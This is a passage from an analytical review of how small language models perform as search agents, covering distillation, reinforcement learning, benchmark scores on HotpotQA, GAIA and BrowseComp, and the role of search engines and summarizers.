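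Training also improves reading. After Kotoge and colleagues trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model as a search agent, its score on the annotated paragraphs rose from 38.6% to 56.5%. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) trained models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters on 3.1 million examples of questions with retrieved sources in *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*. Each model first grades its sources as extensive, basic, incomplete or infeasible, and refuses to answer if they are infeasible. They report that both models beat others with under 4 billion parameters on HotpotQA. Along with the results of Savkin and colleagues, this suggests that how well a small model reads depends partly on its training, not only on its size.

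### Guessing instead of searching

All these reading tests gave the model the text, but a search agent has to decide for itself whether to search. Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters as agents that could search Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-1.7B searched less than Qwen3-32B, even though the smaller model knows less. It searched 1.72 times per question and had an F1 score of 42.3, while Qwen3-32B searched 3.02 times and scored 60.3.

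One question was about the birth country of the director of the film *The Great Silence*. The large model searched for the director, found Sergio Corbucci, searched for his birthplace and answered Italy. The small model wrote that it needed to search for the director, but never issued a search request. It then wrongly named Sergio Leone from memory, expressed doubt about this, and eventually wrote that Corbucci sounded like a Spanish name.

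Small models fail to issue search requests partly because they get the format wrong. Liu and colleagues found that they often write about searching in ordinary prose instead of making a proper request. This can greatly reduce accuracy. Kotoge and colleagues' untrained 0.5-billion-parameter model could read a little but could hardly operate the search loop. It could answer 38.6% of questions from a good paragraph, but as a search agent it averaged 0.6% across seven tests. After distillation and reinforcement learning with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, it averaged 32.9%, close to the teacher's 35.3%.

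Ordinary distillation fixed the model's formatting but didn't make it search much more, so format isn't the whole problem. Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B answer 18,000 training questions from HotpotQA, kept the trajectories with an F1 above 0.65, and trained Qwen3-1.7B to imitate them. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose to 47.9, but it still searched only 1.89 times per question.

The likely reason is that the teacher has memorized more facts than the student. If the teacher remembers who directed a film, it can skip that search and still answer correctly. The student learns from this example to skip the search too, but it doesn't have the fact, so it learns to guess. Among 66 questions that the teacher got right and the distilled student got wrong, the student relied on a false memory or distrusted the search results in 33. It retrieved too little or the wrong material in 23, and reasoned badly in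 13. Some cases had more than one cause.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the student, Qwen3-1.7B, could make use of better evidence by giving it the teacher's evidence for 926 questions that the teacher had answered correctly. They report that accuracy rose from 47.9% to 74.7%, and conclude that finding information is the main bottleneck.

The two figures are not comparable. The 47.9% comes from 500 HotpotQA questions, including ones the teacher failed. The 74.7% comes only from questions the teacher had solved, some of them from another multi-hop test, 2WikiMultiHopQA. The student would presumably have scored above 47.9% on those questions even without help. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the teacher solved every question the distilled student solved. If we treat the F1 scores as percentages of questions answered correctly, the student would already have got 47.9 / 60.3, or 79%, of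 the HotpotQA questions the teacher solved right. The same calculation gives 63% for 2WikiMultiHopQA. The gain could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to about 27 points.

Even on its own, the 74.7% shows that a model with 1.7 billion parameters can answer about three quarters of these questions when the evidence has already been found and condensed for it. This doesn't contradict Pandey's results, because condensing the evidence removes much of the work that Pandey's models had to do. Liu and colleagues' experiments show that small models search too little, but they don't show that small models can read web pages, because Qwen3-32B read the retrieved documents and wrote the summary for every agent, including the smallest.

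### The Always-Search Policy

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to change the examples the student learns from, so that it never sees the teacher rely on memory. They call this the Always-Search Policy. The basic version works as follows:

1. The teacher receives a prompt telling it to act as a "Knowledge-Free" agent. It has to check every fact by searching, even ones that seem like common sense.
2. At each step, a program checks that the teacher has written either a search request or a final answer. If it has done neither, it tries again, and the program discards the trajectory after too many failures.
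3. The researchers keep only trajectories that end in a good answer, with an F1 above 0.65.
4. They also remove any trajectory that doesn't search consistently or that contains phrases such as "I remember".
5. The student trains on what is left.

In another version, the student writes its own trajectories, and training moves its word choices towards the teacher's. The table shows F1 scores for the basic version and the other models, as well as the number of searches per question on HotpotQA.

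| Model | Searches per question | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 1.72 | 42.3 | 22.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary distillation | 1.89 | 47.9 | 25.4 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Always-Search | 2.47 | 57.6 | 29.2 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 2.84 | 58.2 | 32.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 3.02 | 60.3 | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The policy raised Qwen3-1.7B's HotpotQA score 9.7 points above ordinary distillation, almost level with a model nearly five times its size. Training on other HotpotQA questions probably gave the small model an advantage, but it also improved on MuSiQue, which it had not trained on. An even smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 19.4 on HotpotQA before training and 47.0 after.

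On BrowseComp-Plus, however, always searching didn't improve the student's score, which was 10.0, compared with 10.1 after ordinary distillation. Its teacher scored 21.0. A model can do well on HotpotQA just by making the two or three obvious searches that its questions usually need. BrowseComp-Plus questions require a model to work out what to search for, and a habit of searching doesn't help it do that.

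The policy also made the model better at coping with failed searches. Liu and colleagues replaced 10% of the search results with failures, so that the summary reported nothing useful. Scores fell by 12.1 points for models without the policy and by only 2.3 and 1.7 for two versions trained with it. The trained models usually searched again, while the untrained ones tended to make up an answer. The direction of the result is plausible, but the 12.1-point drop is suspiciously large. With fewer than two searches per question, the failures should have affected at most 19% of questions, and the distilled model was getting only about half of its HotpotQA questions right even without failures.

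A harder version of the test retrieved documents that looked relevant but weren't, which could lead the summarizer to report something false. Models trained with the policy lost 4.8 points, compared with 15.3 for the untrained model and 18.7 after ordinary distillation. This is surprising because the policy's prompt includes an instruction to trust whatever the search engine returns. That instruction makes sense for a Wikipedia test but would be dangerous on the open web.

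The summarizer also weakens the case for running such an agent on a phone, because the system needs a 32-billion-parameter model to read the documents. The reading tests suggest that replacing it with a small model would reduce accuracy somewhat. Liu and colleagues report that the trained agent took about 3.1 seconds per question, compared with 10.3 for Qwen3-32B, but they used four data-center graphics processors.

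### When memory is the better bet

Searching is wasteful when the model can already answer from memory. Karpathy's ideal model can tell when its memory isn't enough, and searches only then. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested commercial models such as GPT-5 mini and scored two faults separately: failing to search when the model lacks the answer, and searching when it already has it. According to *SAAS* (2026), training can cause the second fault, because rewarding an agent only for its final answer teaches it to search by default, even when its memory would be enough.

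How sure a model should be before it skips a search depends on how well it uses the results. Let k be the probability that it knows the answer. Let u be its accuracy after searching on questions it didn't know, and s its accuracy after searching on questions it did. Searching gives an expected accuracy of sk + u(1 − k), and memory gives k. Memory is therefore better when

k > u / (1 − s + u).

For Pandey's 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary retrieval, u is 0.080 and s is 0.488, so the threshold is about 14%. Above that threshold, the model should answer from memory even when the answer is probably wrong, because searching is so unlikely to help. With oracle retrieval, the threshold rises to 26%. The model answered 18.5% of the questions correctly from memory, which is between the two thresholds, so ordinary retrieval lowered its score and oracle retrieval raised it. If it could identify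 exactly which questions it answers correctly from memory and used ordinary retrieval only for the rest, it would score 18.5 + 6.5, or 25%.

A hypothetical agent that reads well might have u at 0.75 and s at 0.95. Its threshold would be about 94%, so it should search unless it is almost certain. A small model that reads well will rarely be that certain about obscure facts, so searching every time is close to its best policy. *Evolve*'s rule of sending every factual question to retrieval suits such a model, but it would have lowered the scores of Pandey's models.

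Liu and colleagues tested selective searching by training a small classifier to estimate, from a model's internal activity, whether the model could answer a search query from memory. The model then answered the queries with the highest confidence itself, without searching. The table shows how many points the model's HotpotQA score dropped as a result.

| Share of queries answered from memory | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-1.7B, Always-Search |
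|---|---|---|
| 1% | under 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 15.0 |
| 20% | 5.2 | 22.0 |

The large model could answer a tenth of its queries from memory with almost no drop in its score, but the small model's score fell 4.8 points when it answered from memory only the 5% of queries it was most confident about. At about 2.5 queries per question, that 5% can't have affected more than about 12% of the questions. The small model must therefore have lost most of the correct answers that depended on those queries.

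This can happen even though the researchers found the classifier's confidence estimates to be accurate, because the top 5% is a relative measure. If a model knows very little, even its most confident 5% of queries may include many it can't answer. A fairer test would let the model use its memory only when estimated confidence is above a fixed level, such as 95%. That would probably save few searches, but might not reduce accuracy much. The small models in this test had also learned from trajectories in which the agent acted as if it knew nothing, which may have made them worse at answering from memory. Liu and colleagues give no figures for the untrained Qwen3-1.7B.

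Their conclusion that small models should always search is therefore a little too strong. Always searching is a good default for multi-hop questions about Wikipedia facts when the search engine is decent and whatever reads the results is competent. The small models from Langlais and colleagues, by contrast, label some questions as trivial and answer them without examining the sources closely.

Small models may also drop correct answers too readily. In *EffGen* (2026), models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters tended to drop a correct answer when the retrieved text contradicted it, while models of 14 to 32 billion were more likely to keep it. This could explain some of the cases where Pandey's models knew the answer but got it wrong with ordinary retrieval. It explains the losses with oracle retrieval less convincingly, because the top passage there contained the model's own answer.

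A failure to search can be hard to distinguish from a failure to use the results. *MetaRAG* (2026) counts an agent as searching too little if it answers with an essential fact missing, or if it misuses evidence in a way that should have led to another search. For example, an agent that misreads a page but notices that something doesn't fit can search again and may correct the mistake.

### Scholarly questions

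HotpotQA and Natural Questions mostly ask for a name, a date or a place. Kelber, Jobst and colleagues (2026) tested longer answers in *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?*. They gave Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters a set of 108 research questions that each draw on several papers, along with passages from a library of 165,000 papers. Judge models scored the answers from 1 to 5.

Retrieval lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 4.19 to 3.72 and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 4.32 to 4.04. Kelber and colleagues suggest that long prompts full of passages make writing harder for small models. However, the judges scored organization, coverage and relevance, not accuracy, so a fluent answer from memory could score well even if it was partly invented.

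Retrieval added citations that a reader can check, whereas neither model produced any valid ones without it. The 3-billion-parameter model reached a citation F1 of 17.7% with retrieval and the larger model reached 24.9%, so most citations were still wrong or missing. Fine-tuning the smaller model on scholarly examples raised its quality score to as much as 4.00, nearly level with the larger model.

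The same researchers also used PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe. They supplied the right abstract, passages from their own library, or nothing. The library is mostly computer science and physics, so its passages were largely irrelevant.

| Model | Right abstract | Passages from the wrong field | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.4% | 49.1% | 64.4% |
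| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.6% | 45.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fully fine-tuned | 62.8% | 58.0% | 60.6% |

The larger model gained about 11 points from the right abstract, while the smaller one gained nothing. Both did much worse with irrelevant passages than with none. The three conditions may not have used exactly the same questions, so small differences between them mean little. Fine-tuning nearly removed the harm from irrelevant passages for the 3-billion-parameter model, but the model still benefited little from the right abstract.

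## How well do small models do on long web searches?

The Always-Search Policy didn't raise a small model's score on BrowseComp-Plus. At least three teams have trained 4-billion-parameter agents specifically for long searches, with much better results.

On GAIA, the two best of these agents get about 70% of the questions right, roughly as many as some agents with 30 billion parameters. On BrowseComp, where one question can take dozens of page visits, the three agents get 24% to 30% right, compared with 43% to 53% for two of the strongest 30-billion-parameter agents. The three small agents also had help from other models, so their scores are not due to the small model alone.

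### Training LiteResearcher

In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) started with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gave it two tools. One takes a query and returns a ranked list of links with short extracts. The other takes a link and a description of the information needed, and returns a summary of the page.

Training a search agent with reinforcement learning takes many searches and page visits, 73.2 million in this case. Qu and colleagues estimate that these would have cost between $59,000 and $243,000 on the live web. Live pages also time out or change, so a good search can fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

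The researchers therefore built a local copy of part of the web. A language model wrote questions with short factual answers from Wikipedia and BBC News articles, and a filter removed any that were vague, open-ended or too easy. They then ran each question through a live search engine and saved the pages it found. This expanded the collection from about 10 million pages to about 32 million and cost around $220 in search fees. A local search took 0.15 seconds, about a tenth as long as a live one.

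Next, they deleted the page that each question came from. If the question about the funicular railway had come from the railway company's history page, the agent would have to find the opening year somewhere else. This makes a simple question harder without making it more convoluted. But the deleted page may have been the best source. If all the remaining pages repeated the travel blog's date of 1911, an agent that reported them faithfully would get no reward.

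The small model first learned by imitating Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter agent from Alibaba, which answered questions from this collection and from public ones. Qu and colleagues kept 68,231 of the agent's trajectories, all of which ended in a correct answer, used the tools at least twice, and repeated no request more than three times. Training on these raised the small model's GAIA score from 28.2% to 55.6%. When the trained model failed, it was often because it kept sending the same query or opening the same page until it filled its context window.

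The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning. They had it try each question eight times and kept only the questions it got right between one and seven times. When progress leveled off, they filtered a broader, harder set of questions the same way and continued training on those.

The reason for this filter lies in the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). A judge model gives each try a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of a try, A, is its reward minus the average reward of the eight tries, divided by their standard deviation. Training adjusts the model to increase the average, over all the tries, of

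min(r A, clip(r, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) A).

Here r is the probability of a try under the adjusted model, divided by its probability when the model originally produced it. Training makes the try more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The clip function keeps r between two limits close to 1, so that training doesn't reward changing the model too much in response to one batch. Qu and colleagues update the model only once per batch, so clipping probably has little effect.

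If the model gets a question right once in eight tries, the correct try has an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38, so the rare success has a large effect. If it gets seven right, the one failure has an advantage of −2.65. If all eight tries are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. VibeThinker's training used a similar principle.

The table shows the results in percent. Xbench-DeepSearch is a set of hard search questions, and FRAMES is a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles. The GAIA scores are for questions that involve only text.

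| Stage | GAIA | Xbench-DeepSearch | FRAMES | Humanity's Last Exam | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 28.2 | 21.0 | 36.8 | 9.1 | 1.8 |
| After imitation | 55.6 | 64.3 | 71.2 | 17.2 | 9.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 71.3 | 78.0 | 83.1 | 22.0 | 20.3 |

A separate model that compresses the agent's history raises the BrowseComp score to 27.5%.

Reinforcement learning also eliminated most of the loops. The share of training runs that hit the length limit fell from about 28% to 2%, although the reward included no penalty for repetition.

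Qu and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that reinforcement learning contributed more than imitation did. Imitation produced the larger gain on six of their eight tests, including GAIA, where it added 27 points and reinforcement learning added 16. The exceptions were the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp. That makes sense, because the trajectories the model imitated averaged only 8.7 turns, while a BrowseComp question often requires the agent to open more than 20 pages.

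### Two other small agents

In *RE-TRAC*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got similar scores without reinforcement learning. They used 104,000 examples to train a Qwen3-4B model to imitate GLM-4.7, which has 358 billion parameters. Their agent makes up to eight successive attempts at a question, and starts each new one with a summary of what it has found so far. It scores 70.4% on GAIA and 30.0% on BrowseComp. Imitation can therefore be enough to reach these scores, at least with a very strong teacher and several attempts per question.

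The third agent had more trouble with reinforcement learning. In *AgentCPM-Explore*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) started from the same Qwen3-4B-Thinking model as Qu and colleagues, but trained it on the live web. They found that imitation damaged the model's general abilities, such as following complex instructions. To repair this, they merged the trained model's parameters with those of the original.

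The researchers also found that a model this small easily learned the wrong lessons from unfair penalties. A run might contain sensible reasoning but fail because a website was down or the model left out a bracket. Penalizing the whole run trains the model to avoid the good reasoning along with the mistake. They therefore discarded runs that failed because of network faults or formatting errors, and failed runs that were extremely long. They also discarded very short successful runs, from which the model could learn little. When they turned off the formatting filter or the length filter, the model got worse during training.

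Even with the filters, reinforcement learning raised the GAIA score only from 60.1% to 63.9%. Qu and colleagues attribute the small gain to the instability of the live web. That may be part of the reason, but the two teams also used different questions and different amounts of training, so we can't tell how much of the difference between their results comes from using a local web.

### Scores by size

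The next table compares these agents with larger ones. The figures are percentages that the research teams published, and a dash means their tables give no score.

| Agent | Parameters | GAIA | Xbench-DeepSearch | FRAMES | Humanity's Last Exam | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteResearcher | 4 billion | 71.3 | 78.0 | 83.1 | 22.0 | 27.5 |
| RE-TRAC | 4 billion | 70.4 | 76.6 | – | 22.2 | 30.0 |
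| AgentCPM-Explore | 4 billion | 63.9 | 70.0 | 82.7 | 19.1 | 24.1 |
| MiroThinker | 8 billion | 66.4 | 60.6 | 80.6 | 21.5 | 31.1 |
| WebExplorer | 8 billion | 50.0 | 53.7 | 75.7 | 17.3 | 15.7 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30 billion | 70.9 | 75.0 | 90.6 | 32.9 | 43.4 |
| RE-TRAC | 30 billion | 78.2 | 83.0 | – | 31.5 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 63.5 | 71.0 | 80.2 | 40.8 | 67.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | undisclosed | 71.2 | 66.0 | 85.0 | 24.5 | 19.6 |
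| GPT-5 | undisclosed | 76.4 | 77.8 | – | 35.2 | 54.9 |

Model size seems to matter little on GAIA and Xbench-DeepSearch. The best small agents match Tongyi DeepResearch there and score well above WebExplorer, which has twice as many parameters. But the small agents are far behind Tongyi DeepResearch on Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp.

Tongyi DeepResearch uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it does no more computation per token than LiteResearcher. Its lead on the harder tests may therefore come partly from being able to store more information in its parameters, though the two agents were also trained differently.

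Qu and colleagues say that LiteResearcher has the best GAIA and Xbench-DeepSearch scores of any open-source agent, but this depends on which agents they include. They list WebSailor, a 30-billion-parameter agent, at 53.2% on GAIA, while the AgentCPM paper lists its successor, WebSailor-V2, at 74.1%. The larger RE-TRAC agent scores higher than LiteResearcher on both tests.

All the large models in the table date from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. The table therefore understates how far small agents are behind the best large models at the end of 2026. Even among 2025 models, a GAIA score of 71% is well below the best score, since the AgentCPM team lists ByteDance's Seed-1.8 at 87.4%.

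### A search that took 140 steps

One BrowseComp question asks for an author who fits six clues as of the end of 2023:

1. the author has taught at a university;
2. the author's books have appeared in more than 20 languages;
3. the author has worked as an editor;
4. the author's parents were members of the National Rifle Association (NRA), an American gun-rights group;
5. the author had a recurring nightmare about a wolf creature;
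6. the author has three children, two of them adopted.

The answer is Melissa Marr, who writes fantasy novels. LiteResearcher found her after 35 searches and 47 page visits.

In its first step, the model identified the nightmare as the rarest clue and a good one to start with, but it then searched for the more common clues. These led it to more than 20 wrong people. The NRA clue led to Neal Knox, who was a gun-rights activist, not a novelist. Stephen King did not fit because his father sold vacuum cleaners and had no known connection with the NRA, and David Baldacci did not fit because he has two children.

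At step 113, the model stopped guessing and reasoned that such an odd nightmare had probably come up in an interview. It searched for the words "recurring nightmare", "wolf" and "interview", which it could have done at the beginning, and the results included a Goodreads interview in which Marr describes the dream.

The model then checked the other clues. Wikipedia described Marr as a former university English teacher whose books had appeared in 28 languages. Further searches showed that she had edited anthologies and had three children, two of them adopted. According to an interview in *Lightspeed* magazine, her father was an NRA member. The model counted this as confirmation of the NRA clue, although the question says "parents". This was reasonable because five other clues pointed to Marr.

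The run shows that a small model can keep track of six conditions through a long search, reject candidates for good reasons, and change its approach when it gets stuck. It doesn't show how often this happens, since the researchers chose a run that worked. The model fails on nearly three quarters of BrowseComp questions, even with help. The project page, *LiteResearcher* (Li, Qu and colleagues), has 15 more runs, all successes that the researchers checked by hand.

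Another published success is less convincing. The question was how many former US presidents ran again after losing a general election and lost on their second attempt. The model answered two, which matched the reference answer, and named Martin Van Buren and Millard Fillmore. It excluded Theodore Roosevelt because he hadn't lost a general election before his defeat in 1912. But Fillmore hadn't lost a general election before 1856 either, because he failed to win his party's nomination in 1852. The scoring counted the answer as correct, although at least one of the names was wrong.

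Its reasoning was better on a geometry problem from Humanity's Last Exam. Four squares with sides c, 2c, 3c and 4c stand in a row on the base of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, and the first and last squares touch the other two sides. After several searches failed to find the problem online, the model worked out the answer itself. The squares take up 10c of the base, and the gaps at the two ends take up c/√3 and 4c/√3. This gives

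10c + 5c/√3 = 1,

so c = (6 − √3)/55. VibeThinker's results suggest that small models are good at this kind of problem, and the search agent was able to stop searching when it wasn't helping.

### Would more attempts help?

The AgentCPM paper argues that 4-billion-parameter models can already solve most long web search problems, but not reliably. As evidence, it reports that its model answered 97.09% of GAIA questions correctly at least once in 64 attempts per question.

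Answering a question correctly at least once in 64 attempts is less impressive than it sounds, because a model with only a 5% chance of success on each attempt will do it about 96% of the time. Some of those successes could also be lucky guesses, since GAIA answers are short. Anyone who runs the agent 64 times still has to find out which answer is right.

The obvious way to choose among several attempts is to take the most common answer, but this may recover only a small part of the gain. Zhu and colleagues tried it with larger models on 300 BrowseComp questions. With eight attempts, majority voting raised GLM-4.7's score from 37.7% to 41.7% and that of OpenAI's o4-mini from 25.7% to 34.0%. When the models could build on their earlier attempts, they reached 60.7% and 46.8%. Because these models were larger, applying the result to a 4-billion-parameter agent is an inference, but a small model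 is unlikely to be better at recognizing its own correct answers.

### How much of the score belongs to the small model?

In the main tests, each of the three small agents relied on another model to read and summarize each web page. AgentCPM-Explore used a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, and RE-TRAC used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Qu and colleagues don't name the model that summarized pages for LiteResearcher.

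The AgentCPM team's tests suggest that their agent's results don't depend very much on a strong summarizer. Before reinforcement learning, the agent scored 60.1% on GAIA with the 14-billion-parameter summarizer and 62.1% with GPT-5. With a 4-billion-parameter summarizer, it scored 58.1%, or 60.4% after that summarizer had learned from a larger model. The scores differ by at most four or five questions, so a system made only of 4-billion-parameter models could probably score about 60% on GAIA.

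The score depends on what information the summarizer receives. In these tests, it received only the agent's note about what to look for on the page. When the researchers also gave it the original question, scores ranged from 59% to 69%, depending on the summarizer. Some summarizers were apparently answering the question themselves, so the score no longer measured the small agent, though this setup is useful for anyone who just wants the right answer.

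In *Beyond Turn Limits*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) built DeepMiner, an agent that reads the original text of each page instead of a summary and drops older pages from its context window. They object that summaries lose details, and that training the agent can't improve a separate summarizer. DeepMiner scored 33.5% on BrowseComp and 58.7% on GAIA, but it has 32 billion parameters, so its results don't show that a small model could do as well with raw pages.

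Help with summarizing the agent's history makes a bigger difference on BrowseComp. LiteResearcher scored 27.5% with a model that compressed its history and 20.3% without it. Qu and colleagues don't name that model either. RE-TRAC's 4-billion-parameter agent summarizes its own attempts, and its score rose from 30.0% to 38.5% when GLM-4.7 wrote those summaries instead. The 30-billion-parameter version gained nothing from the same change. This suggests that the smaller model is worse at summarizing its own work, and that 30.0% is a fairer measure of what it can do than 38.5%.

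The small agents also had access to a strong search engine. Qu and colleagues tested LiteResearcher with a commercial search service and another that fetched pages.

### Are the comparisons fair?

Many of the differences between agents' scores are too small to show which agent is better. The text-only part of GAIA has 103 questions, so each question counts for about one point. If we treat these questions as a random sample of similar ones, LiteResearcher's score of 71.3% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Its 0.4-point lead over Tongyi DeepResearch could therefore easily be due to chance, and even its 7.4-point lead over AgentCPM-Explore isn't conclusive.

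Qu and colleagues tested LiteResearcher on a random sample of 400 BrowseComp questions. It answered 110 correctly (27.5%), with a margin of error of about 4 points. That margin is too wide to show which of the small agents is best, but Tongyi DeepResearch scored 43.4%, clearly higher than all of them.

A more serious problem is that the teams took most of their rivals' scores from earlier papers, so the agents didn't all use the same tools. Published scores for the same model also differ. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 24.5% in Qu and colleagues' table and 32% in Zhu and colleagues'.

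Zhu and colleagues also ran several large models with the same search tools. On their 300 BrowseComp questions, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 45.3%, far below its published 67.6%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 54.9%, above its published 49.7%. The published figures cover the full test, but the researchers found that their sample gave very similar scores to the full set. Tools and settings can evidently change a model's score by more than 20 points.

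Their experiments allow a fairer comparison of sizes, because several models used the same method, with up to eight attempts, on the same questions:

| Model | Parameters | BrowseComp, 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 4 billion | 2.7% |
| RE-TRAC | 4 billion | 30.0% |
| RE-TRAC | 30 billion | 53.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 358 billion | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 60.8% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | undisclosed | 66.6% |
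| o3 | undisclosed | 69.8% |

Training greatly improved the small model, but it still answered only about half as many questions correctly as the large models, which had no special training for this method. Size therefore probably still matters a lot on the longest searches.

Training questions that resemble the test questions can also inflate a score. The 7-billion-parameter agent in *CAFE* trained on questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, and its exact-match score on other questions from that set rose from 44.8% to 84.0%. On six sets it hadn't trained on, its average score rose only from 37.0% to 47.3%. The agent beats GPT-5 mini on the average of all seven sets, 52.5% to 50.7%, but is slightly behind when 2WikiMultiHopQA is left out, 47.3% to 47.9%.

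Qu and colleagues don't describe training LiteResearcher on questions from GAIA or BrowseComp, but its multi-hop training questions have a similar structure to BrowseComp's. A program wrote them by linking facts about several people or things into a chain and replacing names with vague descriptions such as "a late antique writer". The researchers don't report checking for overlap between their training questions and the tests.

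They also used GAIA to monitor training and to choose between training methods, which could have tuned the system to GAIA. The effect is probably modest, because reinforcement learning added 15.7 points on GAIA and about 12 points on each of FRAMES, WebWalkerQA and Seal-0, three benchmarks that don't appear in the published comparisons of training methods.

An agent on the live web may find a page that gives the answer to a test question. This is a real possibility for GAIA, whose questions have been public since 2023. Qu and colleagues checked their example runs for leaked answers but don't report checking all the test runs. BrowseComp-Plus reduces this risk by using a fixed set of documents.

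### What a better search engine adds

BrowseComp-Plus also lets researchers change the search engine and keep everything else the same. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with three agents in *AgentIR*. The simplest engine was BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The others used an embedding model, which turns the query and each document into lists of numbers and picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's.

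The paper's own search engine, AgentIR-4B, also uses the reasoning that the agent writes before each search. In one example, an agent searched for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric". An ordinary embedding model treated this as a search for video game studios, but the agent's reasoning showed that it was looking for a musician who had won a Grammy, and that the music was probably progressive house.

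To train AgentIR-4B, the researchers needed searches from the middle of long tasks, each paired with a good result. They had an agent answer questions from an existing collection and saved every query along with the reasoning before it. A language model, given the final answer, then ranked the documents for each query. The researchers used 5,238 of these examples to train AgentIR-4B to score the top document higher than the bottom seven.

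The table shows how often each agent answered correctly.

| Search engine | Tongyi DeepResearch (30 billion) | gpt-oss-120B (120 billion) | GLM-4.7 (358 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 34.0% | 36.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 48.7% | 47.6% | 50.5% |
| The same, with an 8-billion-parameter model reordering the results | 55.7% | 53.5% | 55.5% |
| AgentIR-4B | 66.3% | 67.0% | 64.7% |

The choice of search engine mattered far more here than the choice of agent. Changing the engine from BM25 to AgentIR-4B added more than 30 points to each agent's score. When they used the same engine, the three agents scored within 3 points of each other, although the largest has about 12 times as many parameters as the smallest. The smallest agent had special training for search, which probably helped it keep up.

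AgentIR-4B adds the agent's reasoning to the query and trains the search engine, and both changes improved accuracy. Tongyi DeepResearch's accuracy was 48.7% with neither change, 55.5% with only the reasoning, 59.4% with only the training, and 66.3% with both. The agent also needed fewer searches, about 26 per question compared with 33 for BM25. That would be especially useful to a small model, because each search adds text that it has to keep track of.

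Chen and colleagues didn't test any small agents, so a small one might not gain as much. It should benefit from better search results, as the small models in Ning and colleagues' experiments did when their library grew. But it might benefit less from having its reasoning included in the search. In the music example, the agent correctly guessed from memory that the style with a "euphoric finale" was progressive house. A small model would presumably make more wrong guesses, which could send the search in the wrong direction.

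This improvement is also easier to get when searching a fixed collection, such as a company's files or a set of scientific papers, than when searching the open web. The collection's owner can install an engine like AgentIR-4B, which itself has only 4 billion parameters. An agent that searches the open web usually has to rely on a commercial search engine, which the agent's developers can't retrain.

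## How much does missing world knowledge matter once search is available?

A search engine can return facts that a small model never stored, but an agent still uses what it knows to decide what to search for. Experiments with large models suggest that missing facts hurt an agent a lot while it is looking for the right page, but very little once it has the page. There is less evidence on small models.

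### What knowledge does during a search

Most obviously, a model can use world knowledge to propose candidate answers. LiteResearcher had to search at length to find Melissa Marr. A model that recalled one of Marr's interviews could have proposed her immediately and used its searches to check her against the clues.

Knowledge also supplies search terms. An old newspaper might call the funicular railway a "cable incline", and a model that knows only the word "funicular" could miss the article. In the AgentIR music example, the agent's guess of "progressive house" gave the search engine a term that wasn't in the agent's query.

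World knowledge also helps a model recognize which clue is rare. Many authors have worked as editors, but few have described a recurring nightmare about a wolf creature. That comparison is hard to look up because it comes from having read about many authors. Knowledge also helps a model notice some errors. If a misprint dated the funicular railway to 1808, a model that knew roughly when railways spread would distrust the page, even if it knew nothing about the publisher.

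Researchers have mostly measured the first two of these, so we can only guess how much the others matter for small models. The Marr run is mildly encouraging because a small model recognized the rarest clue at once, though it was slow to act on it.

### How much large agents rely on memory

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports three checks on large agents. In the first, which took away their tools, MiniMax M2.5, a 230-billion-parameter model, still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions. Six models averaged 38.9% across BrowseComp, its Chinese version, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam.

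These figures count a question as answered if any of four attempts was right, so MiniMax M2.5's average accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 11% to 44.5%. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model had seen the question before, since it may have known enough about the subject to work the answer out. Either way, part of a large agent's BrowseComp score may come from what it knew before searching.

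For the second check, the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer from BrowseComp-Plus and left the irrelevant and misleading ones. The agents could still search but could never find confirmation. Average success fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% for the same models without tools. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

The researchers conclude that the agents mostly use search to confirm their guesses, and drop a correct guess when they can't confirm it. That is plausible, but the two conditions also used different prompts. The prompt for models without tools told them to commit to their best educated guess, while the default search prompt told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent following the search prompt has good reason to withhold its guess if it finds nothing, so some of the fall may be appropriate caution. Running the models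 without tools but with the cautious prompt would show how much.

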